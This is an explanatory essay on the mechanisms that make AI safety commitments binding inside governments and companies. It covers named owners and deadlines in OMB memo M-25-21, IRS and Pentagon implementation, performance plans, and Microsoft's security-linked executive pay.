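# Mechanisms that make AI safety commitments binding inside governments and companies

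## What makes a safety commitment binding inside an organisation

Governments and AI companies make public commitments about AI safety. A commitment is a promise to do something, or refrain from doing it, for the sake of AI safety. A benefits agency might promise to check any AI system that helps decide who gets paid. A company might promise to test whether its newest model could help somebody build a weapon before selling access to it. But organisations act only through their departments, offices and teams (units), which already have their own budgets, deadlines and bosses. Whether a commitment changes anything depends on whether and how it reaches those units after it is announced.

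Organisations often do too little to carry out their safety commitments. OMB's *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (2025), a memorandum from the White House budget office, gave US federal agencies a year to put safeguards around their riskiest uses of AI or end those uses. When the year ran out in April 2026, FedScoop asked 28 agencies how they had fared for its article *AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready*. Some had put the safeguards in place, others had reclassified systems so that the safeguards no longer applied, and a few seemed to have missed the deadline.

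*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025) scored 16 companies on eight promises from 2023 and found an average of 53%. Eleven of the 16 scored zero on the promise to protect model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. The scores rest on what companies disclosed, so a company that scored zero may have protected its weights without saying so. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) adds a similar caution about company safety policies: a company that promises little in public may be more or less careful in practice than one that promises a lot.

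### Why units drift away from promises

Suppose a chief executive has promised safety tests. The product team's job is to launch in March, but a thorough test would take until May. In March the chief executive sees "safety testing complete" on a slide and has no practical way of knowing whether the testing took six weeks or one afternoon.

Economists call this the principal-agent problem. The principal wants something done and the agent does it ("agent" here does not refer to AI agents). The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' *Contract Theory* (2016), a plain-language guide to the work of that year's economics laureates, says the problem arises when the two sides have conflicting interests and the principal cannot fully observe what the agent does. It gives the example of a fully insured driver, who may grow careless. The problem would disappear if the insurer could see every careless act,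 because it could then pay for true accidents and not for reckless ones. It would also disappear if drivers were equally careful with or without insurance. Similarly, a memo from the chief executive would be enough if the product team cared about the tests as much as the chief executive did.

Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom showed in 1991 that when a job has many parts and the boss can measure only some of them, people lean toward those parts. Teachers whose pay depends on test scores, for example, may neglect creativity. Safety work can be neglected in the same way, because a disaster that did not happen is harder to measure than a launch date. Oliver Hart's work starts from the fact that no contract can cover every eventuality, so the parties must instead settle who decides when something unforeseen comes up. Safety commitments run into this problem all the time. Nobody can list in advance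 every dangerous thing that a future model might do, so somebody must have the right to stop a launch for a reason that is not on the list.

All of this assumes that the leaders want the result. *Institutionalized Organizations* (Meyer and Rowan, 1977) argues that organisations adopt policies, offices and programmes partly because society expects them to, and because having them brings legitimacy and resources whether or not they work. Close inspection would expose the gap between the policy and the daily work, so organisations inspect loosely and rely on good faith. The paper draws on earlier research in which organisations often broke their own rules and failed to carry out their own decisions. If an AI commitment was adopted for similar reasons, clearer instructions to the units will not help much, because the leaders are not interested in whether it works. The leaders are then the agents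 who need monitoring, and the principal is the public, a legislature or the shareholders.

### Two senses of "binding"

A promise is legally binding when a court or a regulator can enforce it. Inside an organisation, a promise can also be binding in a looser, practical sense if a unit that ignores it faces consequences, such as a blocked launch, a smaller budget, a bad annual rating or hard questioning by the board.

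Legal force and influence on behaviour don't always go together. No court will punish a team leader for missing an internal target, but team leaders still worry about missing one. Darrell West of the Brookings Institution described the federal safeguards to FedScoop as legal obligations, yet at least five departments, including Justice and Homeland Security, had posted no update after the deadline and did not answer the reporters' questions.

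On September 29, 2026, six companies (Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and SpaceX) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, "super intelligence" being the administration's term for AI. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, the agreement created no new regulatory requirements, and President Trump told reporters that it was morally binding. A moral commitment has some value, but it does not bind a unit inside one of these companies until someone at the company stands to lose something by breaking it.

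That second, practical sense is the main subject here. Law is one way to make the consequences of ignoring a duty more serious, and some people think only law can make them serious enough.

### A six-part test

An organisation carries out a commitment through implementation duties, which are written instructions that each give one unit or person a specific task. A duty has a fair chance of binding if it has six parts: an owner (the named person or office answerable for it), an action, a deadline, a success criterion (an observable result that shows others whether the owner did the job), evidence that someone other than the owner sees, and a consequence for failure.

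Little of what makes a safety commitment binding is specific to AI. In *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007), Bovens defined accountability as a relationship between an actor and a forum, such as a boss, a parliament, a court or an audit office. The actor must explain and justify their conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. Bovens insisted that a sanction be possible, even an informal one such as public embarrassment, because otherwise the actor is only providing information. The *AI Accountability Policy Report* (2024) from NTIA, the US Commerce Department's telecommunications and information agency, applied much the same idea to AI, describing a chain in which information feeds into independent evaluation, which feeds into consequences. Seven companies made commitments at the White House in July 2023. Within days, Morar and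 Trivedi, in *How Tech Companies Can Make Recent AI Commitments Count* (2023), criticised the text as vague or incomplete on timelines, accountability and enforcement.

An invented case shows how the parts work together. A regional water authority has promised that "we will test dangerous systems before use". Its operations department wants an AI system to set the dose of chlorine in the drinking water. The director turns the promise into this duty:

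| Part | The water authority's duty |
|---|---|
| Owner | The head of water quality |
| Action | Run the system on a year of recorded sensor data and on 30 simulated sensor faults |
| Deadline | June 1, and in any case before the system controls a live pump |
| Success criterion | The dose stays within the safe range in every run |
| Evidence | The audit office receives the logs and reruns five faults of its own choosing |
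| Consequence | The system stays disconnected until the audit office signs, and a late test lowers the head's annual rating |

Without a named owner, the instruction reads "the authority will test the dosing system". Operations assumes that the supplier ran the tests, but the supplier's contract leaves testing to the buyer. Water quality first hears of the system in May. On June 1 no one has tested it, and every office can truthfully report that it did not disobey the instruction.

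If the commitment names an owner but no specific action, the head of water quality has to "ensure that the system is safe". A conscientious head would run something like the tests in the table, but a busy one would read the supplier's brochure and sign a form, and the director would have no grounds for complaint. If the commitment leaves out only the deadline, the testing may be excellent but never finish. Meanwhile, operations, which nobody told to wait, starts what it calls a pilot on two live pumps.

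If nobody sets a success criterion before a test, whoever judges the results can decide afterwards what counts as a pass, and the system will rarely fail. When the dose goes over the limit in four of the thirty faults, the head can still write that the system performed well overall, and may sincerely believe it.

If nobody else sees the evidence, the head reports a pass and the director can only choose whether to believe it, as with the chief executive's slide. Now suppose everything is in place except the consequence. The auditors rerun their five faults, two fail, and they write to the director, but operations connects the pumps on June 2 anyway. Everyone knows what went wrong, so the authority has transparency, which Bovens distinguishes from accountability.

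A duty can have all six parts and still aim at the wrong thing. Perhaps the fault that eventually poisons the town was not among the thirty, and the head of water quality suspected this, but trying a thirty-first would not have improved the annual rating. Letting the auditors choose their own faults helps a little, since it gives somebody the right to look beyond the list, but no wording of the duty removes the problem.

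The accord of September 2026 is a good real example. The signatories agreed to four layers of control: internal controls on their models, an internal team to check those controls, an external auditor, and an independent committee of the board. They set no deadlines until December. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) lists those deadlines. By December 31, 2026, each company is to form the team, hire the auditor and announce a timetable for its technical controls. By January 31, 2027, it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls in place.

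That is a real gain in actions and deadlines, and outsiders have a fair chance of finding out whether Meta has hired an auditor. But hiring an auditor achieves little by itself. Stan points out that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work and that the pledges remain voluntary. The commitment to a board review is even weaker. According to the White House statement quoted in CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026), the companies "will aim to" have the committee meet by the end of January. The owner is also a whole company, so Google decides which of its offices has to find the auditor and what happens to the head of that office if it doesn't.

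A commitment can also lose the people responsible for it. In 2024, OpenAI dissolved its superalignment team, which worked on controlling AI far more capable than people. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) observes that this triggered no accountability mechanism.

### The tools, and the promises they serve

Most of the other tools add something that a written duty alone lacks. A performance plan sets out the expectations an organisation uses to rate a manager or employee for the year, and sometimes to decide their pay, so that person bears the consequence. A compliance plan is a US agency's published account of how it will meet the budget office's rules on AI. A progress report gives outsiders a regular account of how far an organisation has got. *Who Can Say No?* (2026) proposes that AI companies go further and publish a map of their governance and a register of decisions.

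Internal audit is a team inside the organisation, independent of the people it examines, that checks whether controls work and reports to the board. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (2025) argues that such a team can examine individual models, the systems around them and the company's governance, and can keep examining them as they change. An external auditor is an outside body the organisation hires to check its controls or claims. A board committee is a small group of directors who receive reports from managers and auditors and make sure someone fixes the problems.

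A waiver is a recorded decision that excuses one AI system from a required safeguard. It can be a loophole, but an exception with an official's name on it is easier to challenge than a safeguard skipped without a record. Under the federal rules, as quoted by FedScoop, an agency can grant a waiver where the safeguard would "create an unacceptable impediment to critical agency operation". The request goes to the agency's Chief AI Officer, the official each agency must name to lead its use of AI and manage the risks.

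Agencies and companies use these tools for different kinds of promise. Agencies mostly make commitments about the AI they use, especially high-impact AI, whose output is a principal basis for decisions that significantly affect people's rights or safety. MeriTalk's *OPM Tells Agencies to Expand AI Across Federal Hiring* explains that hiring is one such area. Companies make commitments about the models they build, often in a frontier safety framework, a published policy on how the company assesses and limits severe risks from its most capable models. Keeping a commitment can cost a company more because withholding a model means withholding a product it sells, whereas an agency that switches off a bad system can often go back to doing the job the old way.

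People who have thought about these promises disagree over which part does the binding. Five views are worth taking seriously:

1. Written duties with named owners and deadlines do most of the work, because people carry out tasks that are plainly theirs.
2. Measurable targets in performance plans and pay do it, because managers attend to what their own rating depends on.
3. Independent checks inside the organisation do it, because owners should not mark their own work.
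4. Adjustable goals with public progress reports do it, because AI changes too fast for fixed duties and outsiders can press for honest revisions.
5. Only outside law does it, because an organisation that can write its own duties can also drop them.

Three factual questions divide these views. One is whether government agencies carry out their duties. If agencies with named officials and firm deadlines still fall short, the first view is not enough without one of the others. Another is whether AI companies keep commitments that no law requires, especially expensive ones. A good record there would be strong evidence against the fifth view. The third is whether a tool that works in a public agency also works in a company, and vice versa.

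## The case for written duties with named owners and deadlines

On the administrative view, most promises are broken because no office thinks the work is its job, as happened with testing the water authority's chlorine system. On this view, it is mostly sufficient to write down every part of the commitment, assign each part to one official, set a deadline, and require that official to report on it. Doing nothing is then a choice that a particular official has to make and explain.

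Written duties make it easy to check what officials have done, so the case for them doesn't assume that officials care about AI safety. A department head can find out with one email whether the head of benefits signed an impact assessment by April 3, whereas finding out whether the department's AI is "safe" takes months and a team of engineers.

There is decent evidence that leaving duties unwritten causes inconsistency and confusion. In 2023 GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, found that the government had no common guidance on how agencies should acquire and use AI, so agencies could not manage it consistently. The Pentagon's inspector general, DoD OIG, found that the department's AI office was overdue with its written policy, which left the office's role unclear to the rest of the department and caused confusion between it and the chief information officer. Military Times' *Pentagon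 AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions* (2026) reports that Representative Don Bacon complained at a hearing in May 2025 that the department had plenty of senior people but too little clarity about who was responsible for what. Written assignments should fix that kind of confusion, though they may leave other problems unsolved.

### The budget office's memorandum, step by step

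The fullest American example is memorandum M-25-21, which the Office of Management and Budget (OMB) sent to the heads of all executive departments and agencies on April 3, 2025. It ends with a table of required actions, who must take them, and their deadlines. The main dates, counted from April 3, are listed below. "Large agencies" are the two dozen or so that the Chief Financial Officers Act covers.

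| Due | Duty | Who must do it |
|---|---|---|
| June 2, 2025 (60 days) | Name a Chief AI Officer | Every agency |
| July 2, 2025 (90 days) | Convene an AI governance board | Large agencies |
| September 30, 2025 (180 days) | Publish a compliance plan, and renew it every two years until 2036 | Every agency |
| September 30, 2025 (180 days) | Publish an AI strategy | Large agencies |
| December 29, 2025 (270 days) | Update internal policies and write one on generative AI | Every agency |
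| April 3, 2026 (365 days) | Have minimum practices in place for high-impact AI | Every agency outside the intelligence community |
| Every year | Publish an inventory of AI uses | Every agency except the Defense Department and the intelligence community |

The duties fall due in a sensible order. The owner comes first, and must be senior. In a large agency, the Chief AI Officer must hold a senior executive post or its equivalent and rank high enough to deal regularly with the deputy secretary. If the post changes hands or falls vacant, the agency has 30 days to tell OMB. Next comes the governance board, which the deputy secretary chairs with the Chief AI Officer as vice-chair, so the owner's superior is directly involved. The inventory then shows them what they have to govern. The safeguards, which are the hard part, are due last.

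Those safeguards are seven minimum practices for high-impact AI:

1. Test the system before deployment, in a way that reflects what the agency expects to happen in real use. An agency that cannot see inside a supplier's model may test it by sending it queries and studying the outputs.
2. Write an impact assessment covering the system's purpose, data, costs and likely effects on privacy and rights. Someone in the agency who did not help to develop the system must review it, and the official who accepts the risk must sign.
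3. Monitor the system after deployment for harm and for changes in how it behaves or how people use it.
4. Train the people who operate it.
5. Keep suitable human oversight, with a fail-safe where practicable.
6. Give people affected by a decision a timely human review and a chance to appeal, when appropriate.
7. Let users and the public send feedback, and take it into account.

To stop agencies from simply declaring their systems harmless, OMB listed 15 kinds of use it presumes are high-impact, including diagnosing patients, forecasting crime and deciding who qualifies for benefits. An official who thinks a listed system does not meet the definition must say so in writing to the Chief AI Officer, who can overrule the official at any time.

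If a high-impact use does not comply with the practices, the agency "must safely discontinue use of the AI functionality". One of the two exceptions is a waiver, which only the Chief AI Officer may grant, and the officer may not delegate that power. The officer must find in writing that, for that particular system, following the practice would either increase the overall risk to safety or rights or unacceptably impede critical operations. The agency must report the waiver to OMB within 30 days, with the justification and the evidence. The officer must certify each year that the waiver is still valid, and the agency must publish a summary of it.

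An agency can also avoid the required practices by running a pilot. A trial of limited scale and duration is exempt if the Chief AI Officer certifies it, the agency tracks it centrally, people can opt in or out where possible, and the agency follows the practices where practicable. No numerical threshold defines "limited". The water authority that put its chlorine system on two live pumps and called it a pilot could have asked for this exemption, but it would at least have needed a Chief AI Officer to certify the trial.

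Many of these provisions predate the Trump administration's memo, M-25-21. It replaced OMB's *Advancing Governance, Innovation, and Risk Management for Agency Use of Artificial Intelligence* (M-24-10), which the Biden administration issued in March 2024. The earlier memo already required a governance board, which the deputy secretary chaired at the Treasury, according to the *Department of the Treasury’s Compliance Plan for OMB Memoranda M-24-10* (2024). M-24-10 also required minimum practices for uses that affect rights and safety, and compliance plans every two years until 2036, as Biometric Update reported when the first plans came out. The 2025 memo kept all of these, along with Chief AI Officers, inventories and waivers.

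The 2025 memo merged "rights-impacting" and "safety-impacting" AI into one category, high-impact AI. It also dropped some protections for people affected by AI decisions. M-24-10 required agencies to notify people when AI contributed to a decision against them and, where practicable, to let them opt out in favor of a human decision-maker. The seven practices include neither duty, and the only opt-out left in the 2025 memo is the one for pilots.

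This history gives some support to the administrative view. An administration that wanted faster adoption of AI and fewer bureaucratic restrictions still kept the named owners, deadlines and reports. However, it changed what the owners had to do, and a later memo could change that again.

### How the duty reaches a project team

A duty in a memorandum to the Secretary of the Treasury has to pass through two more documents before it applies to a team of programmers at the tax agency, the Internal Revenue Service (IRS).

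The *U.S. Department of the Treasury Compliance Plan for OMB Memorandum M-25-21* (2025) has each bureau identify its own AI uses and assess their risks, through representatives on an AI Council that meets monthly. The governance board reviews the results and can reclassify a system. A central AI Transformation Office keeps the inventory. If a system does not comply, the department suspends access, halts operations, secures the data and starts repairs. The plan is three pages long and sets no dates of its own. The department expects to need no waivers.

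The other document, the IRS's AI policy, is far more precise. The IRS (2026) issued it on February 10, 2026, as a section of its staff manual. If a team wants a system to help choose which tax returns to audit, the policy presumes that use is high-impact, because the IRS added it to OMB's list of such uses. An "accountable agency official", normally an executive or manager who answers for the results of the work, must approve the use, and that person's name and the date go into the inventory.

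If the official thinks the system is not high-impact after all, they must write down why. A team drawn from several business units then gives a second opinion, and a board makes the final decision. If the system is high-impact, the project team carries out the seven practices, and the same cross-unit team reviews the work before the official accepts the risk. An official who wants to skip a practice must write a risk assessment, take it through the cross-unit team and the board, and send it to the Treasury's Chief AI Officer. Nobody at the IRS can approve the request, and the official must make the case again every year.

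This example shows the administrative view at its best. A vague national promise about trustworthy AI has become a rule that a particular manager cannot switch off a particular safeguard without permission from someone outside the manager's agency. But the change took ten months. The IRS policy replaced an interim one that predated M-25-21, and it came 52 days before the deadline for the practices. The policy also leaves a gap where it matters most to this view, because the heads of business units may decide who is "truly" accountable for a system. They could pick a junior manager who is in no position to refuse.

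Duties can also change when agencies implement them. OMB reserved the decision on waivers for the Chief AI Officer, but the *AI Compliance Plan for OMB Memorandum M-25-21* (2025) from OPM, the government's personnel agency, gives it to the agency's governance board. The officer is vice-chair of the board, so the practical difference may be small. But the board can also consider "technical or operational constraints" as a justification, which sounds much easier to meet than an unacceptable impediment to critical operations. It is also harder to identify who is responsible for a bad waiver when a board approves it.

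Other governments have assigned these duties differently. Canada's 2019 directive on automated decision-making made the assistant deputy minister in charge of the programme, or someone else named by the department's top official, responsible for completing an impact assessment. The owner was therefore usually the person who wanted the system. To balance this, systems with greater potential impact needed more senior approval, and those at the highest of four impact levels needed permission from the Treasury Board, a committee of cabinet ministers. Australia's policy of September 2024 was closer to the American pattern. It gave agencies 90 days to name accountable officials for AI and six months to publish a statement on how they use it.

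Canada's arrangement has an advantage, because a programme head can stop an AI system immediately, while even a diligent central AI officer may have no control over the programme that runs it. OMB partly agrees and encourages agencies to let the officials who answer for a programme's results accept the risks of its AI. The IRS did this but left waivers to the Treasury, which looks like a reasonable compromise.

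### The Pentagon's 64 tasks

M-25-21 does not cover AI inside national security systems, a category that includes weapons. For those, OMB refers agencies to other documents, including the Pentagon's 2022 Responsible AI Strategy and Implementation Pathway. M-25-21 gives all agencies one short list of duties, while the Pathway divides a single department's promise into 64 tasks, which it calls lines of effort, and assigns them to different offices.

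GAO's *Artificial Intelligence*, an October 2026 report to Congress, traces the 64 lines of effort to ethical principles for AI that the Secretary of Defense adopted in February 2020. In May 2021 the Deputy Secretary set out six "tenets" for putting the principles into practice. The department then turned the tenets into the lines of effort in the Pathway. Many of these were meant to produce the tools, processes and resources that people would need to apply the principles at each stage of a system's life.

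The Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Officer (CDAO) writes the guidance and oversees the overall effort. The department's components, such as the military services and the defence agencies, do the work, and the Pathway leaves them to identify the people, expertise and resources for it. According to CDAO officials, one of the first lines of effort to be finished was naming or hiring a lead for responsible AI in each component. This is unsurprising, because naming a lead is about the cheapest task on such a list and a component can do it without taking money from other work.

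This design is attractive because it is specific. An office with one task out of 64 knows what it has to deliver, and a general who has never thought about AI ethics can still see that the training course is late. Its weakness is funding. A component that must pay for a line of effort out of its existing budget has to take staff from work its commanders asked for, and those commanders decide on promotions. The CDAO's Responsible AI Division, at the centre, was also short of staff, with three of its 10 authorised posts filled by February 2026.

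The owner, the CDAO, also moved down a level. It reported directly to the Deputy Secretary of Defense until August 2025, when the department placed it under the Under Secretary for Research and Engineering. OMB, by contrast, put deputy secretaries in charge of governance boards.

### The two designs against the six-part test

As written, both texts do well on the parts that are easy to write.

| Part | M-25-21 | The Pathway |
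|---|---|---|
| Owner | Strong: a Chief AI Officer, and a signature for each accepted risk | Good: an office for every task, but without money or staff attached |
| Action | Clear for plans and inventories, looser for safeguards | Good: 64 separate tasks |
| Deadline | Strong: fixed dates | Weak: no date that forced a finish |
| Success criterion | Weak: no pass mark for any test | Weak: often that a tool or process exists |
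| Evidence | Partial: short answers to OMB and the public | Partial: no charter for the council where components compare notes |
| Consequence | The system must stop, but the official faces no stated penalty | Weak: it rests on principles that nobody has made an order |

The most serious flaw in M-25-21 is that it requires agencies to test high-impact systems before using them but doesn't specify what result would rule a system out. An agency could run a test, see the system do badly, record that it ran the test, and still comply with the testing requirement. The memo does require agencies to stop using AI that "is not performing at an appropriate level", but it leaves them to decide what level is appropriate.

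OMB can fairly say that no single accuracy figure would suit both a program that reads chest scans and one that flags suspicious benefit claims, so somebody closer to the work has to choose the figure. But the memo could have required agencies to write down their own pass mark before testing, which would have added almost no work. The IRS policy doesn't set a pass mark either. It repeats the names of the practices and refers project teams to an internal website for the detailed requirements.

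The meaning of the Pathway's criteria can also shift. In January 2026 the Secretary of Defense issued an AI strategy that put speed first. Under that strategy, responsible AI includes using models free from usage policies that might limit lawful military applications. A task to "promote responsible AI" can therefore change in meaning even if nobody edits it.

OMB asked agencies for a good deal of evidence but accepted short answers. Its *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2025) has nine questions on risk management for each deployed high-impact system. Seven are multiple-choice, such as whether the agency has tested the system and whether an appeal process exists, and none of the nine covers test results. The rules on secrecy are better. An agency may not leave a system out of its public inventory to hide a violation of law or avoid embarrassment. Even when it withholds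 systems for good reason, it must publish how many of them have waivers and how many practices each waiver covers.

An office that doesn't comply with M-25-21 stands to lose an AI system it depends on, a real consequence that most AI commitments lack. However, the agency has to impose this consequence on itself. OMB can ask questions in "periodic accountability reviews", but the memo gives members of the public no rights, so a person refused a benefit by an untested system cannot rely on the memo in court.

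Under the IRS policy, personal penalties don't match the damage a person can do. An employee who pastes taxpayer data into a public chatbot risks discipline "up to and including removal from federal service". An executive who accepts the risk of an untested audit-selection system faces no penalty specified in the policy, although the ordinary rules on misconduct still apply. The employee's duty has all six parts and the executive's has five at most, even though the executive can do far more damage.

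The Pentagon's design is weaker still on this point. Alissa Czyz, who directed the GAO review, discussed the 2021 memo behind the Pathway in KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026). She said the department had signalled that people should implement it, but that "it's not a department instruction", a distinction that people in a military organisation understand.

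### Is it only paperwork?

People who have worked in large bureaucracies are likely to object that duties like these produce plans, boards, inventories and signatures, and that staff filling in forms about safety are not making anything safer. On Meyer and Rowan's account, the forms may exist mainly to reassure outsiders.

There is plenty of evidence for this objection. The Court Services and Offender Supervision Agency, a small federal body that supervises people on probation and parole in Washington, DC, answered a set of questions that OMB (2025) wrote for all compliance plans. When asked what controls would keep non-compliant high-impact AI from reaching the public, the agency replied that it would issue guidance to staff emphasising the importance of the memo. When asked how it would document and validate the minimum practices, it described how it would grant waivers. The agency had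 no AI in public use at the time, so the stakes were low, but its plan contained very little about how it would comply.

But anybody can now read that answer. OMB asked a pointed question, a named official published a weak reply for the agency, and a journalist, a senator or a parolee's lawyer can ask why there was nothing better. Without the form, the agency would have had the same lack of controls, and nobody outside would have known. Readers can also see the mismatch between OPM's waiver process and OMB's rule, because both documents are public.

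The Pathway is a stronger example. Because its 64 lines of effort were written down, GAO could report that 29 of them were incomplete in April 2026. A general promise to use AI responsibly contains no list of tasks to count. FedScoop could also identify a waiver at Los Alamos National Laboratory, for a tool that searches documents, because the Energy Department had listed it.

This reply works only to the extent that the record shows what went wrong. A ticked box next to "testing" is little help to an auditor if the test was weak. The IRS keeps the documentation of an AI use for the life of the system plus three years, but it keeps test logs only until newer ones replace them. An auditor who arrives after a second round of testing may find a complete file but no record of the first test, which could be the one that failed. The remedy is better records, and perhaps less paperwork elsewhere.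 OMB has started cutting paperwork by letting agencies report 20 routine uses, such as summarising meetings and planning travel routes, as a group.

Auditors favour written duties with named owners and deadlines. After the council where Pentagon components discuss responsible AI stopped meeting for months, GAO recommended a charter that sets out its members' duties and how often it meets. According to ExecutiveGov's *GAO Urges Pentagon to Fix Responsible AI Council, Staffing*, GAO also asked Congress to consider ordering the department to act on older recommendations, including one to assign an owner and a timeline for identifying its AI workforce. In an earlier GAO review, the Pentagon said its progress on identifying that workforce was slow because it needed more funding.

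This gives the view some support, but not much. Auditors need written criteria to audit against, so they would probably recommend more of them anyway. GAO also did not think a charter would be enough, since it separately told the Pentagon to address its missing staff.

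## The case for measurable targets in performance plans and pay

On the incentive view, people do what they are rated and paid for. A manager with ten duties and time for six will drop the four that least affect their rating and pay, and safety tests are often among them. The remedy is to base the manager's rating, bonus and promotion partly on a measure of safety, so that good intentions aren't enough.

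Measurable targets in performance plans and pay fill a gap in the administrative view, since a written duty often specifies no penalty for an official who does the job badly. A bonus tied to those targets may motivate even an official who has no interest in AI safety.

Some of the best evidence that targets can work comes from English hospitals. In the early 2000s the government set targets for waiting times, published star ratings that depended heavily on those targets, and put the chief executives of failing hospitals at risk of dismissal. Gwyn Bevan and Christopher Hood report in *What's Measured Is What Matters* (2006) that the share of patients who spent more than four hours in emergency departments fell from 23% in 2002 to 5.3% by the spring of 2004. In *Incentives and Targets in Hospital Care* (2010), Carol Propper and colleagues used differences between the countries of the UK to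 separate the effect of the targets from other changes. They found that the targets cut waiting times without apparent harm to other aspects of care. Hospitals had an advantage, though, because waiting times are easy to measure.

### How a US senior executive's performance plan works

Most of the career managers just below the political appointees in US agencies belong to the Senior Executive Service. By law, each has written performance requirements for the year, which the supervisor sets in consultation with the executive. The Office of Personnel Management provides a standard plan made up of critical elements, such as leading people and achieving results, and the agency adds results specific to the job. At the end of the year, the supervisor proposes a rating, usually on five levels from unsatisfactory to outstanding. A performance review board examines the rating, and the head of the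 agency or a delegate makes it final.

An executive's pay and job both depend on that rating. A career executive rated fully successful or better can receive an award of 5% to 20% of basic pay, which is $10,000 to $40,000 for someone earning $200,000. If the rating is unsatisfactory, the agency must reassign the executive or remove them from the service. It must remove anyone who gets two unsatisfactory ratings within five years, or two ratings below fully successful within three years. Removal usually means demotion to an ordinary civil service post.

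So agencies already have a tool that could make AI duties matter to the people who hold them. But AI safety is not one of the standard elements, and M-25-21 does not tell agencies to write its safeguards into anyone's plan. An agency may do so anyway, though outsiders would have trouble finding out because agencies seldom publish individual plans.

OPM revised the standard plan in February 2025 and made faithful administration of the law and the President's policies a critical element. Those policies include the safeguards in M-25-21, so a supervisor could give credit for following them. But faster adoption of AI is also the President's policy, and a supervisor could just as easily give credit for the number of systems launched.

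Writing a better element wouldn't be hard. For the IRS executive responsible for a system that picks tax returns to audit, it might require the system to pass a test before launch. The executive would set the error limit in writing beforehand, and a team from outside the division would repeat part of the test. An executive who launched the system without a pass could be rated no higher than minimally satisfactory and would lose that year's award.

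### Agency goals, and the Pentagon's goals for speed

Agencies as organisations also have measurable goals, which the GPRA Modernization Act of 2010 requires them to publish in annual performance plans. Large agencies also choose a few priority goals to reach within two years. Each has a named leader, and the agency's head and its chief operating officer, usually the deputy secretary, must review progress every quarter. An agency that misses its goals must give OMB an improvement plan. If it misses them three years in a row, OMB must send Congress recommendations, which can include ending the programme.

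This arrangement is attractive on the incentive view because senior officials must meet four times a year to review a number. But the agency's leaders and OMB choose which numbers to review, and the Act doesn't require any of them to concern safe AI.

The Pentagon's January 2026 AI strategy shows what a department can do when its leaders badly want a result. According to GAO, the strategy set new timelines for developing AI, called for an "AI first" fighting force, and directed the department to measure how new AI capabilities affect its missions. It also set up seven "pace-setting projects", each with a single accountable leader who must demonstrate progress every month. The department was instructed to make the newest commercial models available within 30 days of their public release.

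These duties meet the six-part test better than most of the 64 tasks in the 2022 Pathway because they have individual owners, close deadlines, measures, and a superior who sees the evidence. They are almost entirely about adoption and effect on the mission.

Mission measures would catch some safety failures, since a system that identifies the wrong vehicles is also bad at its mission. They are less likely to catch a system that does well in every exercise but fails in conditions nobody tested. A project leader who must show progress each month will also look for ways to save time, and cutting testing is an obvious one.

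### Microsoft ties pay to security

The most detailed corporate example comes from cybersecurity, where success is hard to measure, as it is in AI safety. In April 2024, a US government review board published its findings on a 2023 intrusion into Microsoft's email service. VietnamPlus' *Dấu ấn điều hành của CEO Satya Nadella tại Microsoft* recounts that the board concluded the intrusion was preventable. Microsoft then promised to base part of its leaders' pay on security.

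Microsoft's *Notice of Annual Shareholders Meeting and Proxy Statement 2025* (2025) gives the details for the year to June 2025. The company had previously judged executives' individual performance under three headings: product and strategy, customers and stakeholders, and culture. It merged the first two and gave the free place to security. For Satya Nadella, the chief executive, the weights produce these target amounts:

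| Part of target pay | Amount | What it depends on |
|---|---|---|
| Salary | $2.5 million | Fixed |
| Cash bonus, financial part (70%) | $5.25 million | Revenue and operating income |
| Cash bonus, security (10%) | $0.75 million | The board's judgement |
| Cash bonus, product, customers and stakeholders (10%) | $0.75 million | The board's judgement |
| Cash bonus, culture (10%) | $0.75 million | The board's judgement |
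| Shares | $50 million | Growth in four kinds of revenue, adjusted for shareholder return |

Security therefore accounted for 10% of the bonus but only 1.25% of target pay. Growth in revenue from Xbox games and services accounted for 15% of the share award. That 15% was worth $7.5 million at target, ten times as much as the security portion of the bonus.

The other top executives had proportionally more at stake. Individual performance decided half of their bonuses, and Brad Smith, Microsoft's president, had told Congress in June 2024 that security would make up a third of that half. Security would therefore account for about a sixth of the bonus, although most of their pay was also in shares.

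The board gave Nadella 140 out of a possible 200 for security, which was worth $1.05 million. Shareholders can check the financial score, because Microsoft published a revenue target of $290.64 billion and a result of $289.18 billion. For security, it published a list of achievements: it had put the equivalent of 34,000 full-time engineers on security, made progress in all six parts of its security programme, and helped more than 700 rural hospitals. These mostly measure effort. The list includes no count of intrusions and no score that would have meant failure, so an outsider can't tell why the result was 140 and not 90.

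Responsible AI had no weight of its own. Promoting it appears among Nadella's achievements under culture, in the same list as recycling servers.

A board's discretion can reduce an executive's pay by more than a formula would, but in Nadella's case the cut depended on his asking for it. For the year to June 2024, before the new weights applied, he asked the board to take the security failures into account, and it cut his bonus from about $10.7 million to $5.2 million. A year later, under the new weights, the most he could have lost for security was $1.5 million, even if he had been on course for a perfect score.

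Satya Nadella's pay for the year to June 2026 was $90.6 million, down from $96.4 million, according to Constantin (2026) in *Microsoft says Stripe’s Collison brings ‘deep expertise in technology’*. Constantin reports that a 5% fall in Xbox content revenue reduced his cash bonus. Even so, the bonus rose to $10.3 million from $9.6 million the year before, according to Rediff's *How Much Is Satya Nadella Paid?*.

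### Microsoft's staff reviews

In August 2024 Microsoft made security a "core priority" for every employee, reaching further down the organisation than most companies do. Thurrott's *Microsoft Asks All of Its Employees to Prioritize Security* reports that each person had to set a security priority in their first review of the new financial year and discuss progress with their manager in later ones. Part of the priority was the same for everyone, and an optional part let employees adapt it to their role. Managers would treat it as a key input when recommending rewards, so neglecting security could affect promotions, raises and bonuses, according to The Verge Today's *Microsoft security performance reviews employees top priority*. The company's head of personnel told staff to put "security above all else" in any trade-off.

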